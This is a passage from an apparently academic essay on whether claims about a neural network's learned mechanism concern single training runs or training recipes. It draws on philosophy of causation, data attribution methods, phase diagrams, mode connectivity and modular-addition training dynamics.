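If each seed's initial weights and data order count as a background, seed 4 makes recipe B fail both versions. Sober would then say that the change has no single causal role in the whole population, though it may still have produced the rule in a particular network. But this theory assumes probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, and fixing the seed makes them exactly 0 or 1. Averaging over seeds instead makes the general claim true. This reading also fits how machine-learning researchers usually report results, as averages over seeds.

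Ellery Eells argued in 1991 that the two levels are almost independent, so "very little (if anything)" about single cases follows from general causal claims, or vice versa. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) gives two examples that seem to support this. Drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, although nobody has ever died that way. A golfer's shot into a tree may cause a hole-in-one by rebounding into the cup, although hitting trees does not generally cause holes-in-one. Seed 4 resembles the golf shot, because recipe B made that network linear while making linear networks rarer overall.

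Daniel Hausman holds instead that general causal claims are generalizations about particular cases. He states this view in *Causal Generalizations and Agency* (1998), and the encyclopedia also attributes it to his *Causal Relata* (2005). Such a generalization can be true even if it doesn't hold in most cases. The encyclopedia compares it to "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", which is true although most mosquitoes don't carry it.

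Hausman's view fits the ten seeds better than Eells's does. The increase of 0.2 is the average of the individual effects, because three networks gained the hierarchical rule and one lost it, and (3 − 1)/10 = 0.2. The general claim therefore implies that the change turned at least a fifth of the seeds hierarchical, but we can't tell from it which ones. The plutonium example is harder for Hausman, because a claim about a recipe that nobody has run would have to generalize over possible runs.

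In *The Mishap at Reichenbach Fall*, Hitchcock (1995) rejects the independence of the two levels in a different way. In his example, Moriarty is about to push a boulder that has a 90% chance of killing Holmes. Watson gets there first and pushes it in a random direction, which lowers the chance to 10%, but the boulder kills Holmes anyway. Watson's push seems to have caused the death, yet pushes of that kind seem to prevent such deaths. Hitchcock argues that the two judgments use different comparisons. Watson's push made death more likely than no push would have, but less likely than Moriarty's push would have. Both comparisons can be made for the single event and for pushes in general.

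Claims about training data also depend on which recipes are compared. Recipe B favors the hierarchical rule compared with recipe A, but it might favor the linear rule compared with a recipe that has even more center-embedded sentences. Specifying the comparison does not by itself resolve the case of seed 4, because the claims about seed 4 and the recipe both compare B with A.

Another part of Hitchcock's account does. For each individual i, Hitchcock considers a function that gives the probability of the effect at each value x of the cause:

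fᵢ(x) = P(Eᵢ | Xᵢ = x)

A general claim describes a function that individuals share, and they share one only if those who are alike in every other relevant respect have the same probabilities. Seeds 4 and 5 start from different weights and see the examples in a different order, so they can respond to the same change in opposite ways without contradicting a general claim. The claim about the recipe averages over these differences, while the claim about seed 4 holds them fixed.

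### What fixing the seed makes possible

With deterministic settings, a researcher can train seed 4 on recipe B, then return to the same initial weights and train on recipe A, so any difference comes from the data. This establishes what would have happened to one individual under a different recipe, which is rare in other sciences. A doctor whose patient recovers after taking a drug cannot see what would have happened to the same patient without it, so medical trials compare groups and measure an average effect.

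The counterfactual still does not settle every question about causes. The encyclopedia describes a terminally ill patient who dies of an accidental morphine overdose. The overdose caused the death even though the illness would have killed the patient anyway. Seed 7 could be similar. It learns the linear rule under both recipes, but the new sentences might have produced that rule by one route while blocking another route that would otherwise have produced it.

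The comparison also works only if the seed gives both runs the same starting point. This usually fails when the networks differ in size. The toy generator described earlier, started from seed 7, produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 and then 12. Suppose a program fills the first layer's weights row by row:

| First layer | First row | Second row | Next layer starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rows of 2 weights | 6, 1 | 8, 11 | 10 |
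| 2 rows of 3 weights | 6, 1, 8 | 11, 10, 5 | 12 |

After the first row, the same numbers end up in different places, and the larger network also has weights with no counterpart in the smaller one, so the single-seed curves in Zhao and colleagues' experiments did not track individual networks as they grew.

Changing the amount of data can cause the same problem, because shuffling 99,999 examples with a given seed may produce a very different order from shuffling 100,000. To measure the effect of one example, a researcher has to remove it without moving the others.

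### Attributing one run to its data

Data attribution, the search for the training examples behind a behavior, can also concern either one run or a training recipe. Biderman and colleagues note that examples seen late in training have more influence on the final network. The answer for one run therefore depends on when that run reached the example, while a method that reshuffles the data averages over the example's possible positions.

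Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, set out to predict how one particular network would have turned out on different data. Let w be a list of weights, one for each training example, where 1 includes the example and 0 removes its contribution while leaving everything else in place. (These are separate from the network's own weights.) Let f(w, s) be some measurement of the network that results from data weights w and seed s, such as its loss on one test example. The two possible targets are:

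- For one run: f(w, s₀), with the seed fixed at s₀
- For the recipe: E_s[f(w, s)], the average over seeds

Most earlier methods aimed at the average. Ilyas and Engstrom show why such methods cannot predict single runs perfectly. If f̂(w) is a method's prediction, its expected squared error over seeds is

E_s[(f̂(w) − f(w, s))²] = (f̂(w) − E_s[f(w, s)])² + Var_s(f(w, s))

A better method can shrink the first term but not the second, which comes from the seed. In the invented example, if a hierarchical network scores 1 and a linear one scores 0, the best single prediction for recipe B is 0.8, and its squared error still averages 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Fixing the seed removes this variance and makes an exact prediction possible.

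MAGIC starts from the finished network and estimates the effect of changing the data with a straight-line approximation:

f̂(w) = f(1, s₀) + ∇f(1, s₀) · (w − 1)

Here 1 stands for the original data, with every example included, and the gradient ∇f gives the effect of a tiny change in each example's weight. The method computes this gradient by working backward through the saved steps of training. At each step, it calculates how a slight change in each example's weight would have altered that update and, through the later updates, the final measurement. Adding up these contributions gives the exact gradient.

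Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method by removing random sets of training examples, retraining with the same seed, and comparing the predicted losses with the actual ones. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the examples removed, the rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Google's Gemma-2B language model, fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

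This is strong evidence that questions about single runs have precise and computable answers, at least for small changes to the data. The predictions got worse when the researchers removed as much as 20% of the examples, because the true effect is not linear. The tests also measured losses rather than switches between rules, and a switch like seed 4's could be an abrupt jump that the gradient at recipe A does not predict.

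The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the gradient only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the analysis then leaves out the influence of the earliest examples. That would be a serious omission if those examples helped determine which rule the network learned.

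### Attributing a distribution to its data

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, ask how the data affect the whole distribution of outcomes. Let P_D be the distribution of a measurement over runs trained on dataset D, and let D∖z be the same dataset without example z. The distributional influence of z is

DistInf(z) = Δ(P_D, P_{D∖z})

where Δ is some measure of the difference between two distributions. It could be the difference between their means, the increase in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is small if one distribution can be turned into the other by moving probability only a short way.

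The choice matters because a distribution can change while its mean stays the same. Suppose ten networks all give the hierarchical answer a probability of 0.5, and removing one training example changes that probability to 0.9 in five of them and 0.1 in the other five. The mean is still 0.5, so the example has no influence by that measure. But the variance has risen from 0 to 0.16, and the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions is 0.4, because each network's probability moved by that amount.

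Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a less extreme case when they trained networks to fit a curve to a set of points. Removing one point shifted the average prediction at a test location the most, but a different point was the most influential in the dataset by Wasserstein distance. Removing that point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. They also predicted that removing certain handwritten digits would reduce the variance of a classifier's output with little effect on its mean, and retraining confirmed this.

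Their method avoids retraining by working from single runs. It takes a sample of trained networks, estimates how each would have differed without the example, and compares the predicted measurements with the original ones. On a task of predicting the strength of concrete, the predicted distribution was closer than the original to the distribution from actual retraining, both in mean and in Wasserstein distance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an estimate that needs less computation, called an influence function, approaches the run-by-run estimate as training continues. In an experiment, the correlation between the two reached about 90%.

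### From single runs to the recipe

Ilyas and Engstrom argue that a perfect method for single runs would also give a perfect answer for the recipe, because one could average its predictions over seeds. This is correct, since the recipe-level quantity is the average of f(w, s) over seeds. The individual predictions also give the whole distribution, including any split that doesn't show in the average.

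Averaging, however, removes errors only if they tend to cancel. If the straight-line approximation misses jumps from the linear rule to the hierarchical one in many runs, the average will miss them too. MAGIC also requires a lot of computation. For each test example, it takes about three to five times as much as training the network. Applying it to 100 seeds would therefore take as much computation as 300 to 500 training runs, whereas retraining all 100 networks on the changed data would take only 100. MAGIC compares better with retraining when researchers want to test many possible changes, because one gradient covers every training example.

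### From the recipe to a single run

Ilyas and Engstrom also point out that the reverse inference fails, since a method could predict the average perfectly without predicting any particular network. Knowing the full distribution would not be enough either. If a change switched one seed from hierarchical to linear and another from linear to hierarchical, it would alter two networks but leave the distribution unchanged, so every measure of distributional influence would be zero.

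The inference is sometimes sound, though, and simple arithmetic shows when. Suppose a change raises the share of hierarchical networks from p to q. The share of runs that it turned hierarchical, u, must satisfy

q − p ≤ u ≤ min(q, 1 − p)

For recipes A and B, u lies between 0.2 and 0.4. If we know only that a network came out hierarchical under recipe B, the probability that it would have been linear under recipe A is therefore between 0.2/0.8 and 0.4/0.8, or 25% to 50%. In the table it is three out of eight, or 37.5%. This range narrows as the general effect becomes more extreme. If p is 0, every network that is hierarchical after the change is hierarchical because of the change.

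Qin and colleagues' experiments come close to this. None of their 50 seeds produced a hierarchical network from right-branching copied sentences alone, so any seed that became hierarchical with center-embedded sentences would not have done so with only right-branching ones. We can say this about each such network without examining its history.

For measurements that vary continuously, the inference depends on how large the effect of the data is compared with the effect of the seed. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, retrained networks on many subsets of the data, with several seeds for each. They divided the variance due to seeds by the variance due to the choice of subset, a ratio they call λ. Their analysis implies that even a perfect prediction of the average would have a correlation of only 1/√(1 + λ) with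 the result of one new run:

| Network and data | λ | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, images (CIFAR-10) | 3.43 | 0.48 |
| BERT, questions and answers (QNLI) | 0.19 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text (WikiText-2) | 0.39 | 0.85 |

The recipe-level answer therefore predicts a single run well in the two language tasks but poorly for the images. These limits apply to runs with fresh seeds. If a particular seed shifted the loss by the same amount on every subset, comparisons between subsets would not change, and the recipe-level answer would predict that seed's responses better than the table suggests.

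Single training examples are a harder case because their effects are small. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, trained small image classifiers with and without each example and tested whether the average effect on each test image differed from zero. On 150 handwritten digits, the average p-value was 0.331 when the initial weights varied and 0.025 when only the order of the examples varied, so the initial weights were the greater source of noise. A few pairs of training and test images showed a stable effect in most of the experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs.

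That advice may be too pessimistic for questions about one run. Nguyen and colleagues calculated the variance by comparing every network trained without the example with every network trained with it, including networks from different seeds. Much of the variation could come from differences between seeds, which a comparison within one seed would remove. But a significant average does not guarantee the same effect in every run. With enough seeds, the average difference between recipes A and B would be highly significant, even though seed 4 showed the opposite difference.

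Sober treats general causal claims as evidence for singular ones. Under his "Connecting Principle", the more strongly a factor promotes an effect in a population, the more support there is for the claim that it caused the effect in a member of that population. He adds that one should use the narrowest population that fits everything known about the individual. For a network with a known seed, that population can shrink to a single run, which a researcher can repeat on other data. When a network is too expensive to retrain, evidence from a wider population of runs may be the best available.

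## Phase diagrams and basins of attraction as explanations

A causal claim about training data or settings usually compares two training recipes. A phase diagram covers a whole range of recipes and shows which type of mechanism training reaches with each one. In physics, a phase diagram shows whether water is solid, liquid or gas at each temperature and pressure. We can use it to explain why a pond froze at −10 °C without tracing individual molecules. Similarly, a network's position on a phase diagram of recipes might explain its algorithm without a history of its weights.

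### From Pizza to Clock

Zhong and colleagues drew a map of this kind for Clock and Pizza, the two algorithms for modular addition. They connected the fixed attention of Model A, the Pizza network, with the ordinary attention of Model B, the Clock network, through a setting called the *attention rate*, α:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

Here M contains the attention weights the network computes, J contains only ones, and M′ contains the weights it uses. Suppose a network computes weights of 0.9 and 0.1 for its two inputs. With α = 1 it uses them unchanged, with α = 0.5 it uses 0.95 and 0.55, and with α = 0 it uses 1 and 1.

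They trained one-layer Transformers with attention rates drawn at random between 0 and 1. The width, or number of values that represent each input, was 128 in one set of runs and varied from 32 to 512 in another. They discarded runs that made errors on held-out sums, set aside those without circular embeddings, and classified the rest by gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance.

Networks mostly learned Pizza at low attention rates and Clock at high ones. The boundary between the two was almost a straight line on a plot of attention rate against width, with wider networks needing a higher attention rate to learn Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number. The boundary also appeared when they changed the activation function or gave the two inputs separate embeddings.

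Whether a run learned Clock or Pizza in this experiment therefore depended mostly on the recipe, not the seed. Far from the boundary, the attention rate and width are usually enough to predict which one a run will learn. The seed matters mainly near the boundary, where runs with almost the same settings can learn either one. The experiment can't measure exactly how much the seed matters, because each run had its own attention rate, so hardly any two runs shared a recipe. But Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with a width of 1,024 and full attention, and obtained a Pizza network only "after several tries".

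The map also leaves out the two-thirds of one-layer networks whose embeddings were not circular. It can explain why a network learned Pizza rather than Clock, but not why it learned either one instead of an unexplained solution.

### Phases of performance

Earlier phase diagrams sorted training runs by how well the networks performed. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) varied the hyperparameters and found four phases: comprehension, grokking, memorization and confusion. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but handles new ones only much later.

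*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) defines the four phases by accuracy. A run that ends below 95% on the training examples is in the confusion phase, and one that reaches 95% on them but ends below 95% on new examples is in the memorization phase. A run that ends with at least 95% on both is in the comprehension phase if its accuracy on new examples was already at least 50% when its training accuracy reached 95%, and in the grokking phase otherwise. The paper maps these phases over learning rate and weight decay for a modular arithmetic task. As the modulus grew from 97 to 1,997, memorization disappeared and comprehension spread, while grokking appeared mainly in between.

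These phases classify runs by performance, so a phase diagram cannot show which algorithm a run learned. A run in the grokking phase may learn the same algorithm as one in the comprehension phase, only later, and a Clock network and a Pizza network can both be in the comprehension phase.

### Boundaries derived from a theory of training

A phase diagram shows where the mechanism changes, but not why it changes there. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, derived the boundaries from simple models of learning and checked them against trained networks. They trained about 80,000 recurrent networks in all, on tasks that require waiting for a fixed delay before responding.

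The networks used two mechanisms. In one, activity passes through a series of *slow points*, where it hardly changes, and reaches the response region when the delay ends. In the other, activity travels around a closed loop, a *limit cycle*, and the network responds during part of each cycle. Both produce the right response during a trial, but afterwards activity continues around the limit cycle and can produce the response again.

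The simple model of a limit cycle has one adjustable number, the frequency r. The output is silent for the first half of each cycle and active for the second half, so r is best when half a cycle lasts exactly as long as the delay. For a delay of 75 milliseconds and a response window of 10 milliseconds, the best r is 1/150 cycles per millisecond, or about 6.7 per second. Below about 5.9 cycles per second, the first half-cycle outlasts the trial and the output never becomes active. Small changes in r have no effect on the loss there, so the gradient is zero and training stops. A learning rate that is too high can move r from near its best value into this flat region. Doubling the delay shrinks the gap between the two frequencies from about 0.8 to 0.2 cycles per second, so training needs smaller steps.

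Kurtkaya and colleagues calculated that the highest workable learning rate falls as a power of the delay, with an exponent between 2 and 3 for limit cycles and between 4 and 5 for slow points. Doubling the delay should therefore divide that rate by 4 to 8 for limit cycles and by 16 to 32 for slow points. This implies three phases, in which networks can learn either mechanism, only limit cycles, or neither. Trained networks showed the same three phases, with exponents of 2.72 for limit cycles and 4.05 for slow points. When the task also required the networks to fall silent for 50 milliseconds after responding, only limit cycles remained.

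Kurtkaya and colleagues conclude that the choice of mechanism "is not random". That is too strong for the phase that allows both mechanisms. For that phase, their diagrams show the proportion of runs that learned each one. The theory explains why both are possible there, but the recipe does not determine which one a particular run will learn.

### A race between two circuits

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) went further in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* by moving a boundary experimentally. They trained two-layer Transformers to predict the next symbol in a sequence. Each training sequence came from one of K *Markov chains*, tables that give the probability of each of ten symbols following the current one.

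A network can generalize by gathering statistics from its input sequence, or it can memorize the K tables and use the sequence to identify the right one. Either approach can use the frequencies of single symbols or of neighboring pairs, which makes four algorithms. Gibson and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each.

Early in training, the networks generalized from single-symbol frequencies. When trained on fewer than about 94 chains, they went on to memorize them. With more, they suddenly developed an *induction head*, a circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and uses what followed them to predict the next one. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 seeds on the same set of 94 chains. Some developed the induction head fairly early, while others still had not after 50,000 steps.

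For each seed, the switch between memorizing and generalizing was sharp, but the value of K at which it happened varied across seeds. As a made-up example, suppose the switching points are normally distributed with mean 94 and standard deviation 5. Half of all seeds would then generalize at K = 94, 84% at K = 99 and over 99.9% at K = 110. The boundary for the recipe is therefore a range of K values, and the seed affects whether the network generalizes only within that range.

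Gibson and colleagues explain the boundary as a race. Suppose circuits a and b both contribute to the network's prediction:

π = ϑπₐ + (1 − ϑ)π_b

Training raises ϑ if circuit a currently predicts better. It also changes circuit a in proportion to ϑ and circuit b in proportion to 1 − ϑ, so the circuit that gets ahead learns faster and the other slows down. Memorizing takes longer when there are more chains, while learning the induction head takes about the same time regardless of their number.

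Two interventions support this account. When Gibson and colleagues slowed learning in the induction circuit, the boundary moved to about twice as many chains. When they sped up memorization by giving the network each chain's identity, the boundary moved to about ten times as many. The first intervention did not change what the network could compute, so the boundary must depend partly on how fast the circuits learn. Zhong and colleagues have weaker evidence for their account of the line between Pizza and Clock. Their account fits the observed boundary, but they did not test it by changing how fast the attention or linear layers learn.

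### Straight lines between trained networks

A phase diagram compares different training recipes. To explain why a single recipe leads to several mechanisms, researchers often appeal to basins of attraction, the sets of starting points from which training leads to the same solution or family of solutions. Researchers can't map these sets directly in a network with millions of weights, so they look for loss barriers between trained networks instead.

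The usual test is *linear mode connectivity*. It takes the weights of two trained networks, θ_A and θ_B, and measures the loss at points on the straight line between them:

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1

(This α is not the attention rate.) The networks are linearly connected if the loss on the line between them never rises above its value at the ends. For example, a network with a single weight w and loss (w² − 1)² has zero loss at w = 1 and w = −1. Solutions at 0.9 and 1.1 are connected because the loss falls to zero between them, but solutions at −1 and 1 are not, because the loss rises to 1 at the midpoint.

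In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) applied this test to the fine-tuned copies of BERT that McCoy, Min and Linzen released, which differed only in their seeds. They first compared the five copies that did best on HANS pairs with misleading word overlap and the five that did worst. The best copies were connected to one another, and so were the worst, but barriers separated the two groups in the loss on ordinary sentence pairs, where all the copies had similar accuracy.

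Juneja and colleagues then grouped the copies by their *convexity gap*, the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between two of them. The copies formed two clusters. Those in the larger one tended to use shortcuts that depend on sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. A copy's cluster predicted its HANS score much better than the sharpness of the loss around it did, although some earlier researchers had linked sharpness to generalization. The clusters also predicted behavior on a second task, recognizing duplicate questions, when the words in the test questions were rearranged.

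Behavior still varied within a cluster, and copies near the edge of one cluster behaved a little more like those in the other. Points between two copies that relied on word overlap also had much lower loss on HANS than either copy, so the region contained better solutions than those training had reached.

### What a barrier can show

Two networks can work the same way and still have a barrier between them. A network with two hidden units can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a second network can compute it with the same two units in the opposite order. Averaging their weights gives each hidden unit an input weight of (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the network halfway between them outputs zero for every input.

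Researchers therefore try to match the units before drawing the line. According to *BUMP* (2026), Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that independently trained networks become linearly connected once their units are matched. Ainsworth and colleagues then showed this for some very wide networks, and in 2025 Theus and colleagues were the first to show it for Transformers, using a broader set of symmetries.

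The result may not extend to large tasks. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), Transformers trained from completely new initial weights were linearly connected only on small datasets. On ImageNet and three large text collections, an extensive search over ways to match their attention heads found no connection. The networks might be in separate basins, or the search might have missed the right match.

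The barriers between the BERT copies are harder to explain by differences in the order of their units. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that networks are usually linearly connected if they share the early part of their training, and these copies shared all of BERT's pretraining. Juneja and colleagues also tried to match the units within each attention head and found them already aligned, though the researchers could not rule out a better match.

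Two networks with a loss barrier on the straight line between them may still be connected by a low-loss path around it. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) proves that in a large enough network, some continuous low-loss path joins any two solutions, even if they use completely different mechanisms. It also reports simple curved paths between such solutions where the straight line had a barrier. It conjectures that the lack of a straight low-loss path between two solutions is closely related to a difference in their mechanisms. These results don't establish whether training would ever follow a path around the barrier.

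### Many starting points, one end

If nearly every starting point leads to the same mechanism, a researcher may not need to know where a particular run began. Sober (1983), in *Equilibrium explanation*, discussed this kind of explanation using R. A. Fisher's account of why many species have about as many males as females. Suppose 80 males and 20 females have 100 offspring. Each offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average 1.25 offspring and the females average 5. Parents who tend to have daughters will then have more grandchildren, and their tendency will spread. As *Darwin, Fisher, and a theory of the evolution of the sex ratio* explains, this advantage disappears as the numbers become equal, and the same argument works with the sexes reversed.

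The population would have reached equal numbers from many other starting points, so the explanation leaves out the path it actually took. Sober concluded that such explanations are not causal, since a causal explanation would describe that path. Lewis's broader account might still count them as causal, because the fact that many other histories would have ended the same way is information about the population's history.

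What the explanation has to contain matters more here than whether to call it "causal". *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* gives the example of a cup of coffee that is at room temperature after hours in an office. The explanation has to cite both the features that set the equilibrium, such as the room's temperature, and those that allowed the coffee to reach it, such as the hours it spent there.

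A phase diagram works well as an explanation for a network deep inside a phase. In Gibson and colleagues' setup, a network trained on far fewer than 94 chains will memorize them, because memorization develops faster than the induction head and reaches a lower loss. Knowing the order in which particular weights changed adds little to this explanation. Similarly, the recurrent networks that had to produce no output after responding learned limit cycles regardless of seed.

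Training time can matter as much as the equilibrium. When the number of chains, K, is between 94 and an estimated 7,000, networks first develop the induction head and later switch to memorization, which has a lower training loss. The delay before the switch grows roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², so it would be 36 times as long for 6,000 chains as for 1,000. If training stopped before the switch, the network would generalize, and explaining it by the equilibrium alone would wrongly identify its mechanism as memorization.

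When one recipe can lead to several basins, an equilibrium explanation can't account for why a network ended in one rather than another. It can show that a BERT copy was likely to end in one of two clusters, or that a network trained on 94 chains would either memorize or generalize, but not which. The runs differ in their starting weights and batches, which an equilibrium explanation omits. It also can't account for network 17's outcome, unless that network began well inside a region of starting weights that nearly all lead to the linear rule.

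There may be no region safely far from a basin boundary. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility in deep learning* (2025) proposes that basins can be *riddled*, which means that every starting point leading to one solution has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different solution. The paper derives this for a minimal network, where even a large gain in the precision of the initial weights barely improves predictions of the outcome. The 80–20 split could still be stable, as with the interleaved starting points described earlier.

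### Basins identified only by their outcomes

Suppose a researcher says that network 17 learned the linear rule because it started in the linear basin, and defines that basin as all the starting points from which training with network 17's batches produces the linear rule. The claim is then true by definition. It explains very little, because the only evidence that the network started in the linear basin is that it learned the linear rule.

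Juneja and colleagues avoid part of this circular reasoning. They found the clusters from the loss on ordinary sentences and then used them to predict answers to HANS, a prediction that could have failed. But they did so by examining finished networks, so they showed where each copy ended up and not why it went there. The final weights determine both the barriers and the HANS answers, so the match between the two does not show that the barriers caused the answers. A barrier could explain the narrower fact that further training seldom changes a network's strategy. In the duplicate-question task, networks near the center of either cluster moved closer to that center as training continued.

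A basin explains more when researchers can work out its shape without looking at the outcomes. Gibson and colleagues did this for the induction head in a simplified Transformer trained on an unlimited supply of chains. Two quantities dominate its training. One, δ, measures how strongly the first layer attends to the previous symbol, and the other, β, measures how strongly the second layer's attention depends on matches to the current symbol. Both start near zero, and the circuit forms when both become large.

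A rough calculation suggests that near this starting point the loss depends only on the product βδ. It would then fall if both quantities became positive, but also if both became negative, and small differences in the initial weights might decide which happened. A more careful calculation adds two small terms:

L(β, δ) ≈ L₀ − c_β β − c_δ δ

Here L₀ is the loss at the starting point. Both c_β and c_δ are positive, so the loss falls as β and δ increase from zero, and training consistently moves toward the induction head. The second term exists because a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the symbol from two steps earlier.

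Gibson and colleagues tested this by randomly replacing the second-to-last symbol of each sequence, which removes that tendency. The theory predicts that δ should then grow with the square of training time rather than linearly, and they found that it did. They could therefore explain why different seeds lead to the induction head without defining the basin by that outcome. But the calculation assumes an unlimited number of chains, so it can't be used to predict which seeds will generalize at K = 94.

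## How far initial weights and early training predict the mechanism

To predict which mechanism a particular seed will produce, researchers would need a rule that links initial weights to mechanisms. Such a rule would give the token view a better explanation than "because of seed 17", since it would apply to every seed and show which changes to the initial weights would have changed the outcome. Researchers now have such a rule for one part of one mechanism.

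### Frequencies competing within a neuron

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons to add modulo p = 23. After training, each neuron's weights follow waves of a single frequency k:

input weight for the number j: α cos(2πkj/p + φ)

output weight for the answer j: β cos(2πkj/p + ψ)

The magnitudes α and β give the heights of the two waves, and the phases φ and ψ give their positions. There are 11 distinct frequencies, because k and p − k produce the same wave.

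Before training, the weights are random, but any list of 23 numbers can be written as the sum of a constant and waves of 11 frequencies. Every neuron therefore starts with all 11 frequencies, each with its own magnitudes and phases, and training makes one of them dominant.

The outcome depends on the *phase misalignment*, D = 2φ − ψ, measured in radians. When D is zero, the neuron's main contribution favors the correct answer most. Otherwise, the peak is shifted away from the correct answer, and when D reaches π (half a circle) the neuron works against it. Early in training, each frequency in each neuron approximately follows three equations:

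dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D

Here t is training time, the step size multiplied by the number of steps. (The paper has a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its equations for the two phases require a plus.) A frequency grows while D is between 0 and π/2, about 1.57, and shrinks while D is between π/2 and π. D moves toward zero in both cases. The equations have no terms for other frequencies or other neurons, so each frequency develops independently. A frequency with larger magnitudes also grows and aligns faster.

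Suppose three frequencies in one neuron start with α = β = 0.02 and differ only in misalignment. At their starting rates, they would change as follows over 0.1 units of training time:

| Initial misalignment D | cos D | Change in α | Change in β | Change in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.955 | +8.8% | +4.4% | −0.07 |
| 1.2 | 0.362 | +3.3% | +1.7% | −0.21 |
| 2.5 | −0.801 | −7.4% | −3.7% | −0.14 |

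According to the equations, the third frequency's output magnitude β falls by about 9% before D drops below 1.57, then starts to grow, but by then it is far behind. When the first frequency's β has grown tenfold, the second's has grown a little over fourfold and the third's only about 10%.

He and colleagues prove that when all frequencies start with equal magnitudes, the one with the least initial misalignment comes to dominate the neuron with high probability, under mild conditions.

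The assumption of equal magnitudes matters. In the same equations, the frequency that starts at 1.2 radians would beat the one at 0.3 if its magnitudes were about 11% larger. Independent random weights usually produce much larger differences than that, so predicting a real neuron's frequency requires both magnitude and misalignment. In He and colleagues' experiments with fully random weights, the winning frequency typically began with a fairly large magnitude and a small misalignment.

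### What the rule leaves out

The proof assumes that each hidden neuron squares its input, that training uses all 23 × 23 = 529 sums, and that the initial weights are so small that the network gives every answer nearly the same probability. It also treats training as continuous change rather than separate steps. Once the weights are large, the neurons affect one another through the loss, so the equations no longer hold.

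Some of the same behavior appears without these assumptions. When He and colleagues used ReLU neurons and started each with one frequency, each neuron kept its frequency and picked up small components at multiples of it. They also trained a network on three quarters of the sums, with strong weight decay. The frequencies competed in a similar way, but the losing ones remained as noise, and the network at first failed on sums it had not seen in either order. Weight decay then removed most of the noise, and accuracy on new sums rose. The competition therefore seems fairly general, although the proof still depends on the assumptions.

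The rule predicts each neuron's frequency but not the network's algorithm, which is a more serious limit for the token view. With 512 neurons and 11 equally likely frequencies, each frequency would get about 47 neurons on average, and the chance that any is missing would be less than 1 in 10²⁰. If the frequencies are equally likely, then, the seed changes which neurons get each frequency, but practically every network has all 11.

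He and colleagues also show why the assignment hardly matters. If the frequencies are equally represented and the phases within each group are balanced, most of the neurons' errors cancel. For 3 + 4, the combined scores have their highest peak at 7 and two peaks half as high at 6 (3 + 3) and 8 (4 + 4). Exchanging two neurons' frequencies, along with their phases and magnitudes, would leave these scores unchanged.

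Experiments that varied only the initial weights are consistent with this. Sager and colleagues trained networks from three seeds with each learning rule. In the networks that learned to add new sums, distance irrelevance stayed above 0.97, well within the Clock range.

The initial draw could matter more in a narrow network. With only 20 neurons, the chance of missing a given frequency would be about 15% (0.909²⁰). Among artificial networks of 128 neurons, He and colleagues found that the loss was lower in those with more frequencies: 1.64 with one, 0.029 with four and below 10⁻¹⁴ with all 11. The initial draw could also matter in networks like Model A, but the three equations cannot explain why that network relied on frequencies 17, 3 and 44, because they assume fixed embeddings and Model A learned its own.

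### Patterns that are nearly present at the start

In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) looked for signs of the final mechanism in networks that learn a logical formula, which is true if all four variables in at least one group are true. Once the weights are translated into a form that refers directly to the variables, a neuron can detect a group by having positive weights on all four of the group's variables. Bebchuk and Shavit measured how far each neuron was from such a pattern by counting the weights that had the wrong sign or were too small.

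Many of the final patterns were already close to complete before training, but this is common by chance. If the signs are random, a neuron has all four right with probability 1/16 and exactly one wrong with probability 4/16, so 31% of neuron-group combinations begin with at most one wrong sign. Some of these patterns were complete by the end of training and others were lost, especially in neurons that already carried many patterns. Simple measures of distance and early movement predicted the final patterns better than the sizes of the raw weights did.

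The networks also rebuilt the same patterns in different places. Bebchuk and Shavit kept the 25% of weights that were largest after training, reset them to their initial values and trained only those. The smaller network's accuracy was already 0.856 before retraining and rose to 0.963 after it, compared with 0.978 for the original, but some of its patterns were in different neurons. The researchers needed the trained network to choose which weights to keep, so the 0.856 is not a prediction from the initial weights alone.

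### Small changes at the start

If a rule like He and colleagues' held for every mechanism, tiny changes to the initial weights would seldom matter, because they could reverse the order of two frequencies only if the two were almost tied. With equal magnitudes and random misalignments, the misalignments of the best two of 11 frequencies would differ by less than a millionth of a radian in about 3.5 neurons per million. Fewer than 2 networks in 1,000 would have such a near tie in any of their 512 neurons.

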